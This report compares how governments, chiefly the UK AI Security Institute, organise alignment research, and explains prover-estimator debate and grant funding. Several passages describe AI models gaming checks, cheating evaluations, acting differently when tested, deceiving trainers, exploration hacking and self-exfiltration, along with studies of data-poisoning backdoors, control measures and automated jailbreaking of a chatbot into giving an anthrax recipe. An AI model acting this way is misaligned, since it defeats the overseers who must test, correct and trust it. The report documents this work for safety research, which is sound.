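# In-house alignment research at AI safety institutes and national laboratories

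## What in-house alignment research is and who does it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do a good deal of it, as do universities and nonprofit groups. Governments started later, and the UK has had a state body for research on AI risks since 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it employs alignment researchers and gives grants to researchers elsewhere. The United States has a much smaller body in the Commerce Department, which mostly tests models, and 17 far older national laboratories under the Department of Energy (DOE).

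A government that wants more alignment research can hire researchers itself, pay a university or a company to hire them, or place the work in a national laboratory. That choice determines who picks the questions, what access the researchers have to unreleased models, whether they can publish, and how easily a new minister can stop the work.

### Alignment research and evaluation

Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do or tends to do, as distinct from changing it. A New York Times story carried by The Indian Express in 2026 described four experts at AISI trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This was evaluation because the experts tested how the chatbot behaved under pressure without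 altering it. AISI passes findings like this to the company that built the model, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

A developer might train a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. The assistant can then learn to tamper with the checks, which earns the reward without doing the job. Counting how often it tampers is evaluation. Alignment researchers try to make the assistant write the program its user requested, for example by redesigning the reward or training a second model to inspect the work.

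Finding out whether the repair worked takes another, harder test, because an assistant that has stopped tampering may get the same score as one that has learned to hide its tampering. AISI researchers are working on a general form of this problem. According to The Indian Express, they study whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently because of it. If models do this, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour anywhere else, which weakens every claim to have aligned a model. It would be hard to classify this work as either evaluation or alignment research, and the classification would matter little.

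The AI Security Institute describes its alignment research with a question that covers both evaluation and improvement: "How reliably do AI systems behave as intended, and how can we improve this?" Elsewhere it separates the evaluation of risks from the search for "solutions like safeguards, alignment, and control". Safeguards, which the anthrax team was attacking, are the features that stop people from misusing a model. Control is the study of how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned, without first having to fix the misalignment.

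The headcount and budget of an institute like AISI don't measure how much alignment research a government does, though people often use them that way. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and alignment is one of seven examples it gives of what they work on, along with cyber misuse, safeguards, control, autonomy, influence over people's views, and the resilience of society.

### In-house research, grants and contracts

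In-house research is done by people who work in a government body. Outside research is done by others and paid for by the government. Science policy calls these intramural and extramural research. The government usually funds outside research through grants or contracts. With a grant, researchers propose a project, the government supports it because it wants such work to exist, and the researchers owe it honest effort and a report. With a contract, the government specifies what it wants to buy and can refuse to pay if the researchers don't deliver it.

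US federal law distinguishes contracts from grants by purpose. An agency should use a contract to acquire something for the government's direct use and a grant to support a public purpose. If it also expects to take a substantial part in the work it supports, it should use a cooperative agreement. This distinction is awkward for alignment research. A government can contract for a test suite with a fixed deadline, but it cannot specify the deliverable for research on how to stop a capable model from deceiving its overseers, because nobody knows yet what a solution would look like.

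Canada's AI safety Catalyst Grants are typical small grants. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten projects that each received C$100,000 for one year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a research organisation outside government that distributes public money. The money goes from a federal department to CIFAR and then to the research projects, and no civil servant directs the work.

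Some arrangements involve little or no money. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has announced a joint research and development agreement between its AI centre and OpenMined, a nonprofit. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can provide a partner with staff, equipment and know-how, but not funds. AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In such arrangements, government employees and outsiders may work on the same problem while paid by their own employers.

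The line between inside and outside is not sharp. An AISI researcher is a government employee, since AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A researcher with a grant works for a university or a nonprofit, which has its own management and its own reasons for wanting the work done. A scientist at a DOE laboratory usually works for a contractor, but in a laboratory that the government owns, often on government computers and on problems that a federal department has chosen. That scientist is an outsider if judged by employer, but about as much an insider as anyone at AISI if judged by who owns the laboratory and sets its purpose. American statistics on federal research spending list contractor-run laboratories separately from those the government runs itself, and it makes sense to treat them as a separate category here too.

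### The British and American institutes

AISI goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Indian Express, Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. That year the government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the UK would have a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the taskforce became that institute. Hogarth still chairs it.

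The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start.

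The department did not name alignment as something it wanted more of or as something it wanted to drop. AISI has continued to support alignment research, although its new name could have suggested that this work would be phased out. Five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund for such research, and it still lists alignment among its own research areas.

The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, with more than £15 million in grants and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Mint reported that the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and The Indian Express put its government backing at £360 million. These larger totals must cover several years, so the annual figure is the one to use in comparisons. The annual figure predates the further £120 million that the government announced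 in October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The American body has had three names in less than three years. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025), and the department kept it within NIST. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

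Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in the first half of 2025. The American centre's current tasks leave little room for alignment research in any strict sense. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre first of all as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and collaborative research. The centre is to help write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess foreign systems, including for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour. This last task comes closest to alignment research, but it concerns what an adversary may have hidden in a model,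 whereas alignment research is mostly about behaviour the developer did not intend.

CAISI's work also touches on alignment. Its research blog has a post on models that cheat in evaluations of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Cheating makes the results unreliable, and it also means the agent is doing something other than what its user asked. NIST has since announced guidance from CAISI on how to prepare for and respond to incidents during the training and evaluation of models. Still, CAISI mainly does in-house evaluation, while AISI does both evaluation and alignment research, so the two are not fully comparable.

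CAISSI receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story mostly about the centre's missing director and its halt in publishing, puts that at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times story, so the ratio is, if anything, closer to one-ninth. This comparison leaves out whatever the DOE laboratories spend on AI safety.

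### Who employs the researchers elsewhere

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (also abbreviated CAISI in English) supports research both inside and outside government. It belongs to the federal innovation department and began with C$50 million over five years. That is about C$10 million a year, roughly the same figure as CAISSI's annual funding but in Canadian dollars. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) sets out a plan with two research streams. CIFAR receives money under a contribution agreement for research on questions that the investigators choose, while the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, carries out projects that the government directs.

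The work that looks most like alignment has so far tended to come through CIFAR. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, lists trustworthy models "aligned with human values" among the themes of the CIFAR grants, and deepfake detection among the 13 projects that the institute has begun with the National Research Council. The Council is now building its own capacity, though again for testing. Its job advertisement, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, sought someone to assemble a team and evaluate the most capable models at scale.

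Canada's largest single commitment in this field may be outside the institute. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* reports that the government is investing $150 million in computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build a safer kind of AI, which is three times the institute's initial five-year budget.

The table lists Canada with seven other countries. The rows for the UK, the US and Canada follow what those governments now publish about their own institutes. The other five rows are less certain because they give each institute's host at its founding, between 2024 and early 2026, and hosts and employers can change even when the institute's name doesn't.

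| Country | Institute and host | Who employs the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department; universities and nonprofits for work on AISI grants |
| US | CAISSI, within NIST in the Commerce Department | The federal government; mostly contractors at the DOE laboratories |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the innovation department | The National Research Council for government-directed projects; mainly universities for work that CIFAR funds |
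| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre of Nanyang Technological University | The university |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | That institute, a research body with government funding |
| France | INESIA, a network under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | The member bodies, among them the computing institute Inria and the cybersecurity agency |
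| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | The agency, a public body at arm's length from the ministries |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | The department |

The name "AI safety institute" does not reliably indicate who does the research. In the UK and Australia, the researchers work in a ministry. Singapore gave the job to a university, which most people would call outside research if the university did not also hold the national title. France's institute is closer to a standing committee of existing laboratories than to a laboratory. A minister who asks for "something like AISI" could get any of these arrangements, and only some of them would put alignment researchers on the government's payroll.

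People who want governments to do more alignment research fall roughly into three groups, though most would accept a mixture of approaches and usually argue over where additional money should go. Some want the state to hire researchers, as AISI does, so that ministers have people at hand who understand the systems and whom developers may trust with unreleased models. Others prefer grants and contracts, because most of the people who can do the work have jobs elsewhere and many will never become civil servants. A third group prefers the DOE laboratories, which already have supercomputers, secure buildings and long experience with dangerous technology. The groups disagree about whether a government can buy research well, and use it, if it does none itself; whether it can hire and keep experts whom developers will pay far more; whether access to secrets justifies the loss of scrutiny and publication;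 how far the researchers depend on AI developers for models, money and colleagues; and how easily politicians can influence the work or end it.

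## The case for employing alignment researchers in government

Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI, argued in an interview carried by The Indian Express that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" and that checking it is the job of democratic institutions. This is a good argument for inspecting models, but it doesn't show that governments should do alignment research. A government could accept it, hire a few dozen testers and leave the search for better training methods to others.

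Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI as a research director in 2024, and he later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that when he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical research aside to advise on policy. He assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, which have the newest models and the computing power for large experiments. He now calls this "a bad take". Some work is easiest to do inside a company, such as experiments that need full access to a leading model's internals. But people who work there tend to treat that part of the field as the important one, and he thinks habit and some groupthink keep the companies' safety teams within a narrow range of strategies. If that range proves too narrow, someone else needs to have been working on the alternatives.

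UK AISI makes a similar pitch to recruits. Its *Expression of Interest*, an open advertisement for its Red Team, offers "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". This freedom probably matters most for slow work with no obvious use in the next model. Irving gives mathematical theory as an example. He told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast that AI companies neglect theory because tinkering has worked so well for them.

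A second advantage is that AISI can study several companies' models. Irving points out that the companies take quite different technical approaches to safeguards and to training a model's character. A researcher at one company can study that company's approach in depth, but rivals won't hand over their unreleased models for comparison. AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and a minister could not learn this from any single company's report.

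Researchers inside government can also pass on what they find without waiting for a commissioned report. In 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In Irving's first few days at the institute, officials asked him to check the technical wording of commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, published its findings six days later.

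Irving told Reed that AISI, unlike his earlier employers, was close to national security agencies, to policy and to other governments. "Sometimes governments only listen to governments," he said. When AISI took its own research to another government together with work by METR or Apollo, two outside groups that test models, officials gave the combined work more attention than they would have given METR or Apollo alone.

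Most of this testimony comes from people who have worked for AISI, including the interviewer, Reed, who said on 80,000 Hours that he used to work there, mostly on testing models before release. Irving does, however, distinguish between work that is good because AISI is part of the government and work that is good because AISI is an independent group of talented people. A well-funded nonprofit has no product to sell either, so only the first kind of work is an argument for employing researchers in government.

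### How AISI divides the work

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) separates research on risks from research on solutions. The institute had three teams for solutions: Safeguards Analysis; Control, which tries to keep a possibly misaligned model from doing harm; and Alignment, which looks for ways to train models that don't attempt harm in the first place. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains why the institute needs the Alignment team. Its researchers expect control methods to become unreliable above some level of capability, because human auditors will no longer be able to keep up.

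AISI's Alignment Team mainly used theory to look for training methods that would work on models more capable than today's. The Red Team has a separate alignment group that looks for misbehaviour in the models companies are building now. According to the job advertisement, this group studies whether models deceive their trainers, sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of a company's systems. It tests models before and after release and works directly with companies' safety teams on how they train and monitor their models. A second group in the Red Team attacks safeguards against misuse, and a third stress-tests companies' control measures.

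At UK AISI, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, belongs mostly to the Model Transparency team. The institute advertised jobs on the team in mid-2026 under the title *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, and Joseph Bloom leads the team, according to another copy of the advertisement. A third notice describes the team's task as keeping tests and monitoring reliable as models become less transparent. Testers now look for signs of deception in the reasoning that models often write out before they answer, but AISI's agenda anticipates models that reason without legible text. Its researchers therefore compare methods that look only at a model's output with methods that read its internal activity, such as a simple statistical detector trained to recognise deception.

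Irving says AISI has several teams because some risks are further away than others. Developers already defend against people who want help with biological weapons, so AISI's staff can attack those defences and report which ones fail. When AISI began its control research, no developer had comparable defences against its own models, so staff had to build simulated ones to attack. Alignment researchers have even less to attack, because nobody can show that any method will work on a system more capable than its supervisors. The alignment team therefore had to start by working out what would count as showing this.

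### From a safety case to separate problems

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody can yet write a convincing one for the alignment of a highly capable model. The Alignment Team's method was to sketch one anyway. The researchers took a proposed training method, imagined a developer that had used it, and listed every claim the developer would have to defend, marking where evidence was missing. They then restated each gap as a problem that a specialist in, say, game theory could work on without understanding the whole argument. In the team's agenda, also from May 2025, UK AISI planned for its own staff to define these problems and for outside specialists who weren't yet working on alignment to be paid to do much of the work of solving them.

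The team began with honesty. A deceptive system can hide whatever its overseers most need to know, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a plan would do harm. The first sketch was built around debate, a way of training in which two AI systems argue and the winning strategy is supposed to be the truth. A developer that relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
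2. The game rewards correct answers, provided that the players are good at it.
3. The system will go on behaving in much the same way once people use it.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for the intended use.

Each claim has weaknesses. The first fails if a model deliberately avoids trying certain behaviour during training, so that training never rewards it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The fourth leaves open which answers will be wrong. Standard theory can guarantee an error rate of, for example, one in a thousand, but it treats the errors as random. A capable model with bad intentions could stay within that rate and make its errors where they would do the most damage.

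One problem the team isolated, called eliciting bad contexts, is to find the inputs that would make a given model behave maliciously. This is a much smaller task for interpretability researchers than decoding an entire network. Researchers who work on debate can assume that somebody will solve it and continue with their own part. The team thought there were enough such problems for ten times as many theorists to work on, though it made that estimate in a post inviting applications for funding.

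A reader commenting on the agenda reasonably objected that some ideas may be too big to define before studying them. The agenda lists "systematic human error" as a problem to formalise, and the reader asked which human errors would not count as systematic in a sufficiently detailed model. Someone replied that a more modest start would be to assume that human judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and to have the protocol report that it is uncertain whenever errors in that fraction could reverse the result. This is still a large assumption about people, as the person replying conceded. The first reader didn't expect debate to succeed but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway, which is perhaps the best argument for the method.

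### Obfuscated arguments

The team's most developed theoretical result concerns the second claim, that the game rewards correct answers. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the original idea of debate in 2018. In a code review, for example, one system writes a large program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes only a step that relies on a library, claiming that the installed version differs from the documentation. A human can check the installed version in a minute and settle the debate without reading the program.

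Debate works if the critic can find the flaw in the other debater's argument. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a way to make that practically impossible, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the first debater rests a conclusion on 100 independent subclaims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is about 37% (0.99^100), so the conclusion is probably unsupported. But the critic has to name a bad subclaim, and whichever one it names will almost certainly hold up. The human judge checks it, finds nothing wrong and declares the first debater the winner.

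A cleaner example from number theory uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but no known method can factor it in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts that no interval contains one. The critic knows that one of these assertions is false, but would have to factor the number to identify which. Much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that nobody can do this.

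Irving and two colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier avoided the problem by making the first debater write out its complete argument in steps a human could judge. That protects the honest side, but for the large program it means documenting why every piece of code works, which is work that debate was meant to spare people.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two players different jobs. The prover answers the question and defends the answer. The estimator never has to find a flaw and only gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

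1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover gets a small starting reward that depends on how far the two agree.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it. It also declares whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol works out what they imply for the original claim and compares this with the estimator's earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction the prover declared, the prover gains points in proportion to the gap. If they differ in the other direction, it loses points. Whatever one player gains, the other loses.
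4. The prover picks one subclaim to examine further, and the players repeat steps 2 and 3 on it, for more points than before.
5. At the bottom level, a human judges a claim simple enough to check, and the protocol compares the estimator's figure with the human's verdict.

The prover now has to find a mistake in the estimator's numbers, whereas under the old rules the critic had to find the mistake. In the example with 100 subclaims, suppose the estimator gives each subclaim 99% and the conclusion 37%. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them and can only pick a subclaim and declare that 99% is too low. If the human finds the subclaim true, the prover gains 0.01 points, and if the human finds it false, the prover loses 0.99. Over 100 such attempts, the prover can expect 99 small gains and one large loss, which cancel exactly. To do better, it would need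 to know more than the estimator does about where the bad subclaim is.

This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. An honest prover may have a correct proof of 100 steps and know that every step is right. The estimator can again give 99% for each step and 37% for the whole proof. Its estimate for the conclusion is then off by 63 percentage points, but the prover can only expose the error on a single step, which is one percentage point. To an outside observer, the correct proof therefore looks the same as the obfuscated argument.

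Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that meet a condition they call stability. An argument is stable with factor ρ if, when each subclaim has some small chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong conclusion is never more than ρ times as large. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure if no two errors ever occurred together. Their contrasting example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies have found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug survives even if a sixth of all the studies are flawed, and ρ is only 4, so a 1% chance of error in each favourable study gives at most a 4% chance that the majority is overturned. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence and does badly with long arguments in which every step must be correct.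 For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs instead.

Their main theorem has two parts. First, if an honest prover can answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable, it can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, where d is the number of levels in the debate. This holds against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. The second part protects against dishonest provers and does not depend on stability. For any prover, there is an estimator that needs not too much more computing power than the prover and limits the prover's average score to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore get only about 60% of the score an honest prover could count on. When the only available argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer,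 but a prover still gains nothing from an obfuscated argument.

From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive that the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly after training if two conditions hold. Every question must have a stable argument that the prover can supply, and training must settle into an equilibrium where the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover's strategy.

The result depends heavily on that condition. The proof builds its estimator by correcting a set of initial guesses until the prover can no longer tell them from the truth. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but leaves open whether ordinary training would find one. The compute the estimator needs also grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a step, so in practice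 the prover would have to split 100 subclaims over several levels. The proof also assumes that the human verdict at the bottom is correct, which is the assumption that worried the reader of the agenda.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability didn't support the proof. Three theorists at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and they co-wrote the July 2026 revision. Theory ought to work this way, and the correction depended on AISI's staff having published the proof where outsiders could check it.

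### What researchers have tested on real models

Tests of debate with language models in 2023 and 2024 gave some encouraging results, with judges reaching more accurate answers on standard question sets. But these tests used simpler forms of debate, without an estimator that assigns probabilities. In their 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list experiments with language models as the central open question. The theorem does not show whether obfuscated arguments turn up in practice or whether real arguments are stable enough, both questions that AISI raised in its own agenda.

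The closest thing to debate in large-scale use may be in mathematics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical follow-up paper on stability, cites a training method in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test of a related protocol, with one model as prover and another as verifier. The experimenters gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 hard science questions and told it to argue for wrong ones. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question it for up to 12 rounds and was not told about the deception. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 cases (6.1%). With a more strategic method of deception, this rose to 18 cases (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance. The weaker model caught the stronger one more than nine times in ten, which is mildly good news.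 But Sonnet followed two scripted strategies and had no training in how to win, so the test doesn't show how a model would do after being rewarded for thousands of successful deceptions.

AISI's experimental work has progressed further on safeguards and security than on debate. Three studies from 2025 are fairly representative of this work, and all three are borderline cases of alignment research as this report defines it.

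*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much training data an attacker must corrupt to plant hidden behaviour in a model. AISI ran the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Most people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Producing gibberish is harmless, and the experiment leaves open whether the same number of documents could plant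 a more dangerous behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could be kept from learning dangerous information in the first place. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, worked with AISI staff to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To simulate an attack, they trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the removed material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with existing protections added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

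The third study produced AgentHarm, a public set of tests for whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks. AISI reports that leading models complied with malicious requests surprisingly often, even when nobody tried to trick them. Simple, reusable prompts overcame the remaining refusals, and the models could still complete harmful multi-step tasks afterwards.

### Which results needed a government employer

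Developing prover-estimator debate required no secret information or access to an unreleased model. Two of its three original authors worked at Google DeepMind and only Irving worked for the government, while the theorists who repaired the proof were at universities. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which develops an alternative using a different kind of interactive proof, came from outside researchers with support from AISI's Alignment Project. A government that wanted only theorems could have got them through grants.

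EleutherAI could probably have done the filtering study with another partner and enough computing time, and many university groups build tests like AgentHarm. The poisoning study is a slightly better case for AISI, because a company that found such a weakness on its own would have some reason to keep quiet about it. A partner with no product makes publication more likely, though the Turing Institute has no product either.

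It is harder to imagine an organisation outside government using these results as AISI does. AISI keeps some AgentHarm tasks unpublished and tests new models on them before release. A university department would have been much less likely to get the early access to Mythos that AISI had, although outside groups such as METR also test some unreleased models on terms that developers set. The advantage of working in government is clearest in research on threats. UK AISI promised that its new team on the risks of AI agents would draw on expertise "only available within government", above all in the national security agencies. An outside researcher who does not know which attacks the security services worry about may well propose the wrong defence against a weapon.

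So the work that depended most on being done in government was mostly evaluations and advice, and the alignment theory depended on it least. Several of the researchers who worked on that theory have since left to continue it elsewhere. In 2026, Irving and two colleagues from the Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus to found Resolution, a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, California. More of the team's researchers were to follow. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to use AI systems for much of the research. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has promised it $108 million, which is more than AISI's annual budget, and a further $52 million if hiring goes well and the computing needs arise.

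Irving says that he left AISI for family reasons, calls it his favourite job so far and still urges researchers to apply, so his departure is little evidence against working in government. He told Reed that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, because one more person adds less at a company that already has many. But he made the same argument for moving to nonprofits. Resolution's founders say they want independence because they may have to announce loudly that alignment is failing, and because they want to avoid being drawn into the same few research strategies as everyone else. These are reasons not to join an AI company, but a nonprofit meets both needs at least as well as a government department does.

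AISI can still claim some credit for Resolution. The founders write that one of their main reasons for joining forces was having worked together while some of them were at AISI and others at Timaeus. The Alignment Team also ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and if the government had employed no one able to divide up the debate safety case for outside specialists, it is hard to see who would have done it.

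When Irving arrived at AISI, about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases and the rest was on broader questions, from statistics to how fast AI might progress. By the end, 20% was on alignment, and he split the other 80% across most of AISI's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. From a minister's point of view, this is a chief scientist's job, but it left one of the field's more experienced alignment researchers with little time for alignment.

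## The case for funding outside researchers

The three theorists who repaired AISI's debate proof did so while working at universities in California and Texas. People who prefer grants and contracts expect much of alignment research to be done this way. Specialists in complexity theory, economics, statistics and cognitive science have knowledge the field needs, and few of them will give up a professorship to join a ministry. With a grant, a professor can assign two students to an alignment problem for a year and return to other work if they make no progress.

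The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set up its largest grant fund with researchers from other fields in mind. *The Alignment Project*, its official call for proposals, invites applications from people who are only beginning to explore alignment. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the research questions by discipline, so that an economist can go straight to the economics questions.

The argument for many teams is partly arithmetic. To use invented numbers, suppose a government funds 60 projects and each has a 3% chance of producing something that matters. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is about 84% (1 − 0.97^60). Then suppose all 60 rely on the same assumption about future AI systems, which has an even chance of being wrong. Each project can still have a 3% chance overall (6% if the assumption is right and zero if it is wrong), but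 the chance of at least one success falls to about 49%. The 60 grants are therefore much more likely to produce a success if the recipients disagree about such assumptions.

OpenAI, one of the fund's corporate backers, makes a similar case in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company says it has an advantage in research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but none in many other kinds of research. It wants outside teams to work from different assumptions, partly because today's dominant methods may stop working as models improve. OpenAI has reasons to look supportive of independent research, but its argument agrees with Irving's complaint that the companies' safety teams stay within a narrow range of strategies.

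Supporters also like that grants avoid the civil service pay scale. The benefit is limited, because universities have their own pay scales and usually pay a postdoctoral researcher less than a government institute pays a senior scientist. Nonprofits have more freedom to set salaries. For professors, keeping their current jobs is probably a bigger attraction than pay.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the programme offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits shared among the funded projects, and venture capital for anyone who could turn an alignment method into a business. The Canadian government, two British research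 funders, several philanthropies and some AI companies also backed it. Its advisory board included the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Yoshua Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

The new fund started with about $20 million, which was a lot for the field. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was also Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed.) The new fund was still much smaller than the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research.

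*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the UK AI Security Institute chose among more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility and originality, among other things, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. About one applicant in 13 received funding, but more than half of those shortlisted did, so shortlisting was the more selective stage.

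The UK AI Security Institute promised to make shortlisting decisions a week after its application deadline of 10 September 2025. Shortlisted applicants would have four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a member of staff, and final decisions would follow by 19 November. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The 60 projects came from eight countries.

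By then, new backers had increased the fund from £15 million to £27 million, with £5.6 million of the increase coming from OpenAI. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the later contributions nearly doubled the number AISI could support. Resolution's founders, some of whom had run the fund, round its total up to £30 million.

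### What the grants pay for

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is using its grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. At Stanford University, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and their grant pays for testing it at a larger scale.

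Canada chose four projects for the fund through CIFAR. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, wants to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to reveal. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures, but a service that handles 100 million a day would have about 100. Jiang proposes to apply statistical tools for rare events, which language model evaluators seldom use.

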